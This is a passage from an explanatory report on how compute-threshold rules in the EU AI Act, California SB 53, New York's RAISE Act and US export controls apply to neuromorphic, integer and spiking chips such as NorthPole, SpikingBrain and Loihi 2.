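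NorthPole's total operation rate is also easy to calculate. At 28,356 tokens per second, the 16 chips performed about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second to generate text. Processing the users' prompts, which were as long as the answers, doubled this to about 3.4 × 10¹⁴, or around 5% of the chips' combined peak rate in 4-bit arithmetic. By the same calculation, the H100 at batch size 1 reached about 0.5% of its 16-bit peak.

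These are integer operations, so a law written in terms of FLOP might not cover them. That would be a gap in the law's wording, since integer multiplications are as easy to count as floating-point ones.

### What energy per output can regulate

Energy per output is a reasonable way to compare battery-powered devices that do the same task. It would be a poor substitute for training compute because it measures how efficiently a finished model runs on particular hardware.

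IBM's researchers first trained the benchmark model on a trillion tokens in 16-bit arithmetic, which takes about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula. They then trained it on another 8.5 billion tokens to recover the accuracy lost in the move to low-precision integers, which added less than 1% to the training compute. Generating a token with the trained model took 0.024 joules on NorthPole and 1.72 joules on an H100 at batch size 1, but the training compute was the same in both cases. A regulator therefore could not infer the training compute from the energy per token alone. A much larger model on an efficient chip could even use less energy per token than a small one on an inefficient chip.

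An operator could also change the energy per output without changing the model or the chip. The H100 used about an eighth as much energy per token because it served more users at once. A rule based on energy per output would have to fix the batch size, the length of the text and the number format, as well as the model's accuracy.

Total training energy would be closer to what a threshold is meant to measure, but like any energy measurement, it depends on the chip's efficiency. If a new chip halves the energy per operation, a developer can train the same model with half the energy and stay below an energy threshold set for older chips. This problem gets worse as neuromorphic chips become more efficient.

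A chip that only does inference can still contribute to training compute. In reinforcement learning, a developer could generate a model's practice attempts on NorthPole and update its weights on GPUs. A NorthPole rack would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year at its peak 4-bit rate, or about 1.9 × 10²³ at the utilisation in IBM's benchmark. A regulator that exempted NorthPole because it cannot train models would leave these operations out of the training total.

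### SpikingBrain's training ran on GPUs

NorthPole doesn't use spikes, so it can't show whether a spiking model would escape operation counts. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe two language models that do use spikes, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 76 billion, of which about 12 billion are active for each token. They trained both on hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

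Both models began as Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight transformer already trained on 18 trillion tokens. Pan and colleagues replaced most or all of its standard attention with versions that handle long texts more efficiently. In many of the larger model's layers, they also made 16 copies of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and trained the copies to specialise. The smaller model then trained on about 150 billion more tokens and the larger one on about 160 billion.

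Pan and colleagues report the models' main results in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and then apply the spikes to the pre-trained models, although they could have used spikes during training. Fitting the spike settings of the 7-billion-parameter model took about an hour and a half on a single GPU. Adding the spikes reduced average scores by about 2%.

Standard methods are enough to estimate the training compute. The table applies the 6 × N × D formula, counting only active parameters.

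| Training | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Share of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the starting model | 7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 7.6% |
| Conversion to SpikingBrain-7B | 7 billion | 150 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 0.06% |
| Conversion to SpikingBrain-76B | 12 billion | 160 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.12% |

Later fine-tuning on questions, dialogues and reasoning problems used at most about 9 billion tokens per model, so it barely changes these figures. Even including the compute used to train the starting model, each SpikingBrain model took about a thirteenth of 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

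SpikingBrain's operations can be counted. Pan and colleagues report a utilisation of 23.4%, which they could calculate only by counting FLOP. SpikingBrain is below the threshold because it is small and its developers reused an existing model. The 7-billion-parameter model processed 1,558 tokens per second on each GPU, so 150 billion tokens take about 27,000 GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of the chip-hours Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

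SpikingBrain's reuse of Qwen is a bigger problem for a verifier than its spikes. A perfect meter on the MetaX cluster would have recorded 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the smaller model and missed over 99% of the computation behind it. The same problem would arise with any model that a developer imports and trains further, brain-inspired or not.

### How much arithmetic the spikes save

SpikingBrain turns each value that enters a layer's matrix multiplication into a whole number of spikes. The threshold for a spike depends on the average size of the values:

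threshold = average absolute value ÷ k

number of spikes = value ÷ threshold, rounded to a whole number

The setting k controls how many spikes the model uses. Suppose the average absolute value is 0.5 and k is 2, so the threshold is 0.25. A value of 1.3 then becomes 5 spikes. A GPU treats the 5 as an integer and multiplies each weight by it once. An event-driven chip could instead receive five separate spikes and add the weight each time. A more compact code writes 5 in binary, as 101, and needs only two spikes, one worth 4 and one worth 1.

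With a compact code of this kind, the smaller model averages 1.13 spikes per value. Each spike triggers one addition for every connection it reaches, so the chip would do about 1.13 additions per connection, about 43% below the usual count of 2 operations.

Pan and colleagues also report that 69% of the spike slots are empty, but this doesn't imply a larger saving, because they spread each value over three time steps. That gives three slots where an ordinary model has one multiplication. With 31% of the slots filled, each value still produces about one spike on average.

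The estimated energy saving is much larger, at 97.7%. Pan and colleagues use published figures of 1.5 trillionths of a joule for a 16-bit multiplication and addition, and 0.03 for an 8-bit addition. Multiplying 0.03 by 1.13 spikes gives about 0.034. Nearly all of the saving comes from each operation using less energy, so energy use could fall by a factor of more than 40 while the number of operations fell by less than half.

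The energy figure is also only an estimate for hardware the team did not use. Pan and colleagues note that it assumes an asynchronous chip that behaves ideally, and *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which describes the next version of the model, calls the saving theoretical.

### Could large training runs move to neuromorphic chips?

Pan and colleagues believe they were the first to train brain-inspired language models at large scale on non-Nvidia hardware. If they are right, nobody had trained such a model at that scale on neuromorphic chips when they published in 2025.

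The best reason to expect a shift away from GPUs is the cost of electricity. If a neuromorphic chip could train a large model with a tenth of the energy, developers short of power for their data centres would have a strong incentive to use it. GPUs may also dominate partly because of circumstance. Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that transformers became standard partly because GPUs were already good at multiplying dense matrices, which made other designs less attractive. SpikingBrain's developers have shown that converting an existing transformer takes less than 2% of the compute needed to train one from scratch, so companies with suitable chips could adapt existing models instead of waiting for new ones.

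The chips would first need arithmetic precise enough for training and much more memory. Each NorthPole chip has 192 megabytes in its cores, and 440 cards can run a model with 120 billion parameters, according to DeBole and colleagues. Training also requires storing the optimizer's state. For Llama 3.1 405B, the weights and optimizer state in a 32-bit format would fill the core memory of about 25,000 NorthPole chips, not counting the intermediate values that the backward pass needs.

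Developers would also need a way for models to learn from spikes at this scale. When spikes are part of training, SpikingBrain's method ignores the rounding step in the backward pass and calculates the corrections as in conventional training. The backward pass accounts for about two-thirds of training compute, so using spikes to reduce compute in the forward pass would leave most of the total unchanged.

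The neurons would also have to fire rarely. Xu and colleagues warn that converting a dense network to spikes adds overhead and can leave the network less sparse than expected. They find that neuromorphic energy savings are most reliable in always-on sensors that rarely detect anything. Language models may not have such long inactive periods. Kashif and colleagues add that neuromorphic chips are still made in small runs and are hard to integrate with conventional software.

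If developers overcame these obstacles, some training runs that a FLOP threshold now covers could fall below it, but spiking would probably reduce operation counts by much less than a factor of a hundred. At SpikingBrain's spike rate, using spikes in the forward pass alone would cut training from 6 operations per parameter per token to about 5.1, reducing a run of 10²⁵ operations to 8.6 × 10²⁴. If spikes cut the backward pass by the same proportion, the run would take about 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A hundredfold reduction would require both passes to average 0.02 spikes per value, instead of 1.13, without any loss of the model's ability.

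## Laws and export rules that count operations

A verifier can count operations on integer and spiking chips, but a compute law may not cover those operations. The EU sets its threshold in floating-point operations. California and New York also count integer operations, and US export controls multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. None of these rules requires the chip to count its own operations.

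### Which operations the laws cover

The EU AI Act places extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would exceed that total in about a month.

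The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The word "assignment" is odd because engineers don't usually count storing a value as an operation. Suppose a chip multiplies two numbers, stores the product, adds it to a sum and stores the result. The usual count is two operations, but a literal reader of the Act could count four. A run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual count would then total 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross the threshold. The Commission's formula leaves out assignments, so this reading is unlikely to matter in practice.

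California's SB 53, finalized in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and wording. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeds the EU threshold but not the two American ones.

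New York's legislators first chose a broader unit. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) quotes the original bill as covering "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". Because of the "e.g.", a regulator could have argued that synaptic operations counted too. The amended version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, omits that phrase. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as closely tracking California's law, so the legislators probably made the change to match California's wording, not to exempt a type of chip. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

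The American wording goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Kashif and colleagues give its reporting threshold as 10²⁶ FLOPs, but the order also counted integer operations. It set a separate threshold for computing clusters, which Ansari gives as 10²⁰ operations per second with networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that peak rate takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 51,000 in 8-bit, so whether a cluster of 75,000 H100s exceeded the threshold would have depended on the number format.

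### What evidence a developer may use

In the EU, a developer may estimate its training compute by any method. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two, one based on chip usage and one on the model's design. Developers must document their assumptions, and the estimate must, in the developer's best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used between 5.6 × 10²⁴ and 1.04 × 10²⁵, a range that extends above the threshold.

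The two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differ by about 17%, so a 30% margin is enough for a developer with good records. It would be too small for most outsiders, who have to guess utilisation.

The Commission also wants developers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. This seems right for a law about models, since training the same model on the same dataset takes about the same number of operations in either format.

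The EU total depends on what each computation was for, so it differs from what a perfect meter on the developer's chips would show. The table compares the two for several kinds of work that the European Commission lists.

| Kind of work | In the EU total? | On the developer's chip meter? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private training data, including samples later thrown away | Yes | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer builds on | Yes | Only if it happened on the same chips |
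| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No | Yes |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No | Yes |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers | No | Yes |
| Training the larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from | No | Only if it happened on the same chips |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Yes |

The last row can make a large difference. Chips often discard the intermediate values of the forward pass to free memory, then recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the work rises from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. A developer that reported the meter's reading without adjustment would overstate the legal total by a third. The Commission would still accept this error because it measures error as a share of the reported figure, which here is 2 out of 8, or 25%.

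The row on existing weights covers computation that hardware meters can miss. For SpikingBrain, the EU total would include the computation used to train the original Qwen weights, which a meter on its developers' cluster would not have recorded. California's and New York's laws also count the original training run when a developer modifies an existing model.

The Commission leaves out the larger model's training in distillation, the technique of training a small model on a large one's outputs. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, generates a trillion tokens of private data for a model with 8 billion parameters:

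- generating the data: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ FLOP
- training the small model: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP

The small model's total is about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold, even though it may have gained much of the larger model's ability. New York's original bill would have covered some distilled models if their compute cost more than $5 million, but the amended Act has no such rule.

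### Reporting and enforcement

A developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The guidelines are not legally binding, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes, but the Commission uses them in enforcement. It can demand information, evaluate models and, since 2 August 2026, fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to ask for chip logs, but a developer is not required to own chips with protected meters.

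The two American states' laws require less, with no prescribed estimation method or margin of error. A developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but doesn't have to include training compute. In effect, a developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations.

New York could change this without new legislation. Large developers there must file a disclosure statement with a new state office. The Act requires the statement to include names, addresses and owners, and lets the office require other information. The office could ask developers for their training compute and how they calculated it.

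By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, and whether a developer could tell before training starts. These two aims can conflict. A developer can predict its operation count from the planned model and dataset, but an outsider can't confirm the count without the developer's records or hardware evidence.

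### Total processing performance

Export officials need to classify a chip before anyone has trained a model on it, so they look at its peak rate. The main US measure for AI chips is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The rate is for multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Each of these counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer number going into the multiplication. For an H100, the calculation is:

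- 16-bit: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

If the formats give different results, the highest result applies. The main limit, in entry 3A090 of the US control list, is 4,800, and an H100's result is more than three times that. Lower limits apply to chips with high performance per unit of area.

Multiplying by bit length prevents manufacturers from changing a chip's score just by advertising a different format. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations both score 4,800. Integer and floating-point operations count the same, so an integer-only accelerator has no advantage.

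TPP also ignores sparsity. The manufacturer of a chip that can skip zeros must use the chip's rate for dense matrices, in which it skips nothing. The advertised speed of Intel's Loihi 2 seems to include skipped work. Intel's headline figure for the Hala Point system works out at about 17 trillion 8-bit operations per second per chip, a TPP of about 139. Counting two operations for each synapse that the system can process gives a TPP of about 5. Both figures are far below the limit of 4,800, which applies to each chip, so putting 1,152 of these chips in one system doesn't change the result.

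It is less clear whether Loihi 2 should have a TPP at all. When a spike carries no value, the chip adds a weight without multiplying anything, so the operation doesn't fit the definition of a multiply-accumulate. Spikes that carry integers do require a multiplication. A chip that supported only spikes without values could perform many additions and arguably have a TPP of zero.

A note to 3A090 lists neural processors and in-memory processors among the chips it can cover, so designers can't escape the rule by putting the arithmetic inside the memory. The rule is harder to apply to analogue versions of these chips, because a voltage has no bit length. The first version of the rule, from October 2022, treated every analogue operation as 8 bits long, but the Commerce Department dropped that line when it rewrote the entry in 2023. The entry now doesn't specify which bit length to use. A manufacturer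 might use the precision of the converters that turn digital inputs into voltages.

A manufacturer can't avoid the limits by adding encryption. The US control list, published on eCFR, has separate entries for encryption products that meet the performance limits in 3A090. A chip with the encrypted links that FlexHEG requires would therefore still face the controls for AI chips.

TPP doesn't measure how much training a chip has done, so two H100s have the same TPP even if one has run for three years and the other has never been used.

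As introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location after they are sold, such as timing how long they take to reply to trusted servers. It would also require exporters to report signs that chips had been diverted or altered. A location check could help a verifier find chips missing from a register, but the bill would not require chips to count operations.

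### An older measure, and an entry for neural computers

Export lists also have an older measure for computers, adjusted peak performance, which counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. For each processor, an exporter divides the operations per clock cycle by the length of the cycle, then multiplies by 0.9 for a vector processor (one that works on many numbers at once) or 0.3 for any other. An H100 can do 67 trillion of these operations per second, so with the 0.9 multiplier it scores about 60. A chip that can't do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic scores zero, even if it trains AI quickly.

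This is the only measure here with a clock cycle in its formula. An asynchronous chip with 64-bit arithmetic would have no cycle time to divide its operation count by. The exporter could measure the chip's top speed instead, but the result would depend on the voltage and temperature during the test.

Neuromorphic hardware has its own entry, 4A004, in the EU's list of dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. The entry covers "neural computers", devices that mimic neurons and are distinguished by hardware that can change the weights and number of its connections in response to earlier data. The US entry with the same number has the same heading, according to the unofficial copy in *Classification Details*. The entry has no minimum speed, so a small research system could fall under it.

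Loihi 2 fits the first part of the definition well because its learning circuits change weights on the chip. It is less clear whether the chip must also change the number of connections, or whether setting a weight to zero would be enough. NorthPole probably falls outside the definition, despite its brain-inspired layout, because it can't learn. An H100 can train a neural network, but software controls how the weights change, and the hardware isn't designed to mimic neurons.

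### Three chips under each rule

The table applies these definitions to an H100, an accelerator that can only do integer arithmetic, and Loihi 2.

| Rule | H100 | Integer-only accelerator | Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Settled for floating-point work; open for integer work | Open | Open |
| California and New York | Settled: all its arithmetic counts | Settled: all its arithmetic counts | Its integer arithmetic counts; learning after release is open |
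| Total processing performance | Settled: about 15,800 | Settled: rate × bit length | Open: about 5 or 139, both under the limit |
| Adjusted peak performance | Settled: about 60 | Settled: zero | Settled: zero |
| Neural computer entry | Very probably outside | Outside, unless the hardware adapts its own connections | Probably inside |

The most important open question is whether the EU AI Act counts integer operations. A developer could argue that Article 51 covers only floating-point operations, and that integer multiplication doesn't meet the Act's definition of one. If that argument succeeded, the developer could train on ordinary GPUs in integer arithmetic and report very little. Gensyn trained Open-1B mostly in 8-bit integers, so this is technically possible, though slower.

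The Commission could reasonably reply that its guidance counts "all operations" equally. Its formula for language models uses only the number of parameters and tokens, so a developer using it would get the same answer whichever format the chip used. The Commission could also argue that the Act uses FLOP as a unit of computation, much as engineers measure an electric motor in horsepower. This reading fits the law's purpose better, but the phrase after "all operations", "independently of floating-point precision", suggests that the drafters were thinking only of different floating-point formats. The EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

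Loihi 2 raises the same question, and it also makes operations harder to count from the model's design. The Commission's design-based method multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. In a spiking network, the operations in each pass depend on how many neurons fire, so a developer could hardly stay within the 30% margin without measuring that activity. The developer could use the chip's counters of synaptic operations and neuron updates, so here the existing guidance would in practice lead a developer to measure in hardware.

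The California and New York laws avoid most of these difficulties because they count integer operations, which include Loihi 2's additions and multiplications. Skipped operations probably don't count, since both laws refer to the computing power "used" for training. Learning after release is harder to classify. Both laws include modifications the developer makes to a model, but a robot that adapts in a customer's factory changes without the developer's involvement. The EU's description of cumulative compute covers work to improve a model "prior to deployment", so it also seems to exclude such learning.

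Analogue chips are the clearest gap in the state laws. They can compute by multiplying voltages, which is neither an integer nor a floating-point operation, although a regulator might count the equivalent digital operations. New York's original phrase, "computational operations", would have covered analogue chips more easily.

### The threshold as a first filter

The best argument for an operation threshold is that it takes little effort to apply. A developer can estimate the total before training, and most companies can see at once that they are far below the threshold. Regulators can then spend their time on the remaining models. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*) but considers it the most suitable measure for now.

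Critics say the threshold soon becomes outdated, but they disagree about whether it then catches too many models or too few. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and the Commission had not committed to updating it.

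Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP, and reviewing it regularly. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace it would also grow tenfold in about 20 months, so the regular reviews may matter more than the number chosen now.

The other complaint is that the threshold misses capable models that need less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today could take 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, well under the EU threshold. Kashif and colleagues make a similar argument about neuromorphic chips, although the savings they expect are mostly in energy. Raising the threshold would make this worse, because more of the efficient models would fall below it.

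Supporters can reply that efficiency gains also help the largest developers. A company with a better method usually applies it to a bigger run, so the most capable models are still likely to be among those trained with the most compute. The threshold is therefore useful for finding the current leaders. It doesn't help with a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, because smaller developers will reach that level with less compute over time. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

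In the EU, a developer whose model is above the compute threshold can try to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* (Paul, Weiss). It could use this power on a capable model trained on spiking chips, whatever the courts decided about integer arithmetic, but it would first have to know that the model existed.

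California and New York have no equivalent power to designate a single model. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside both laws, however capable it is, unless legislators change the definition.
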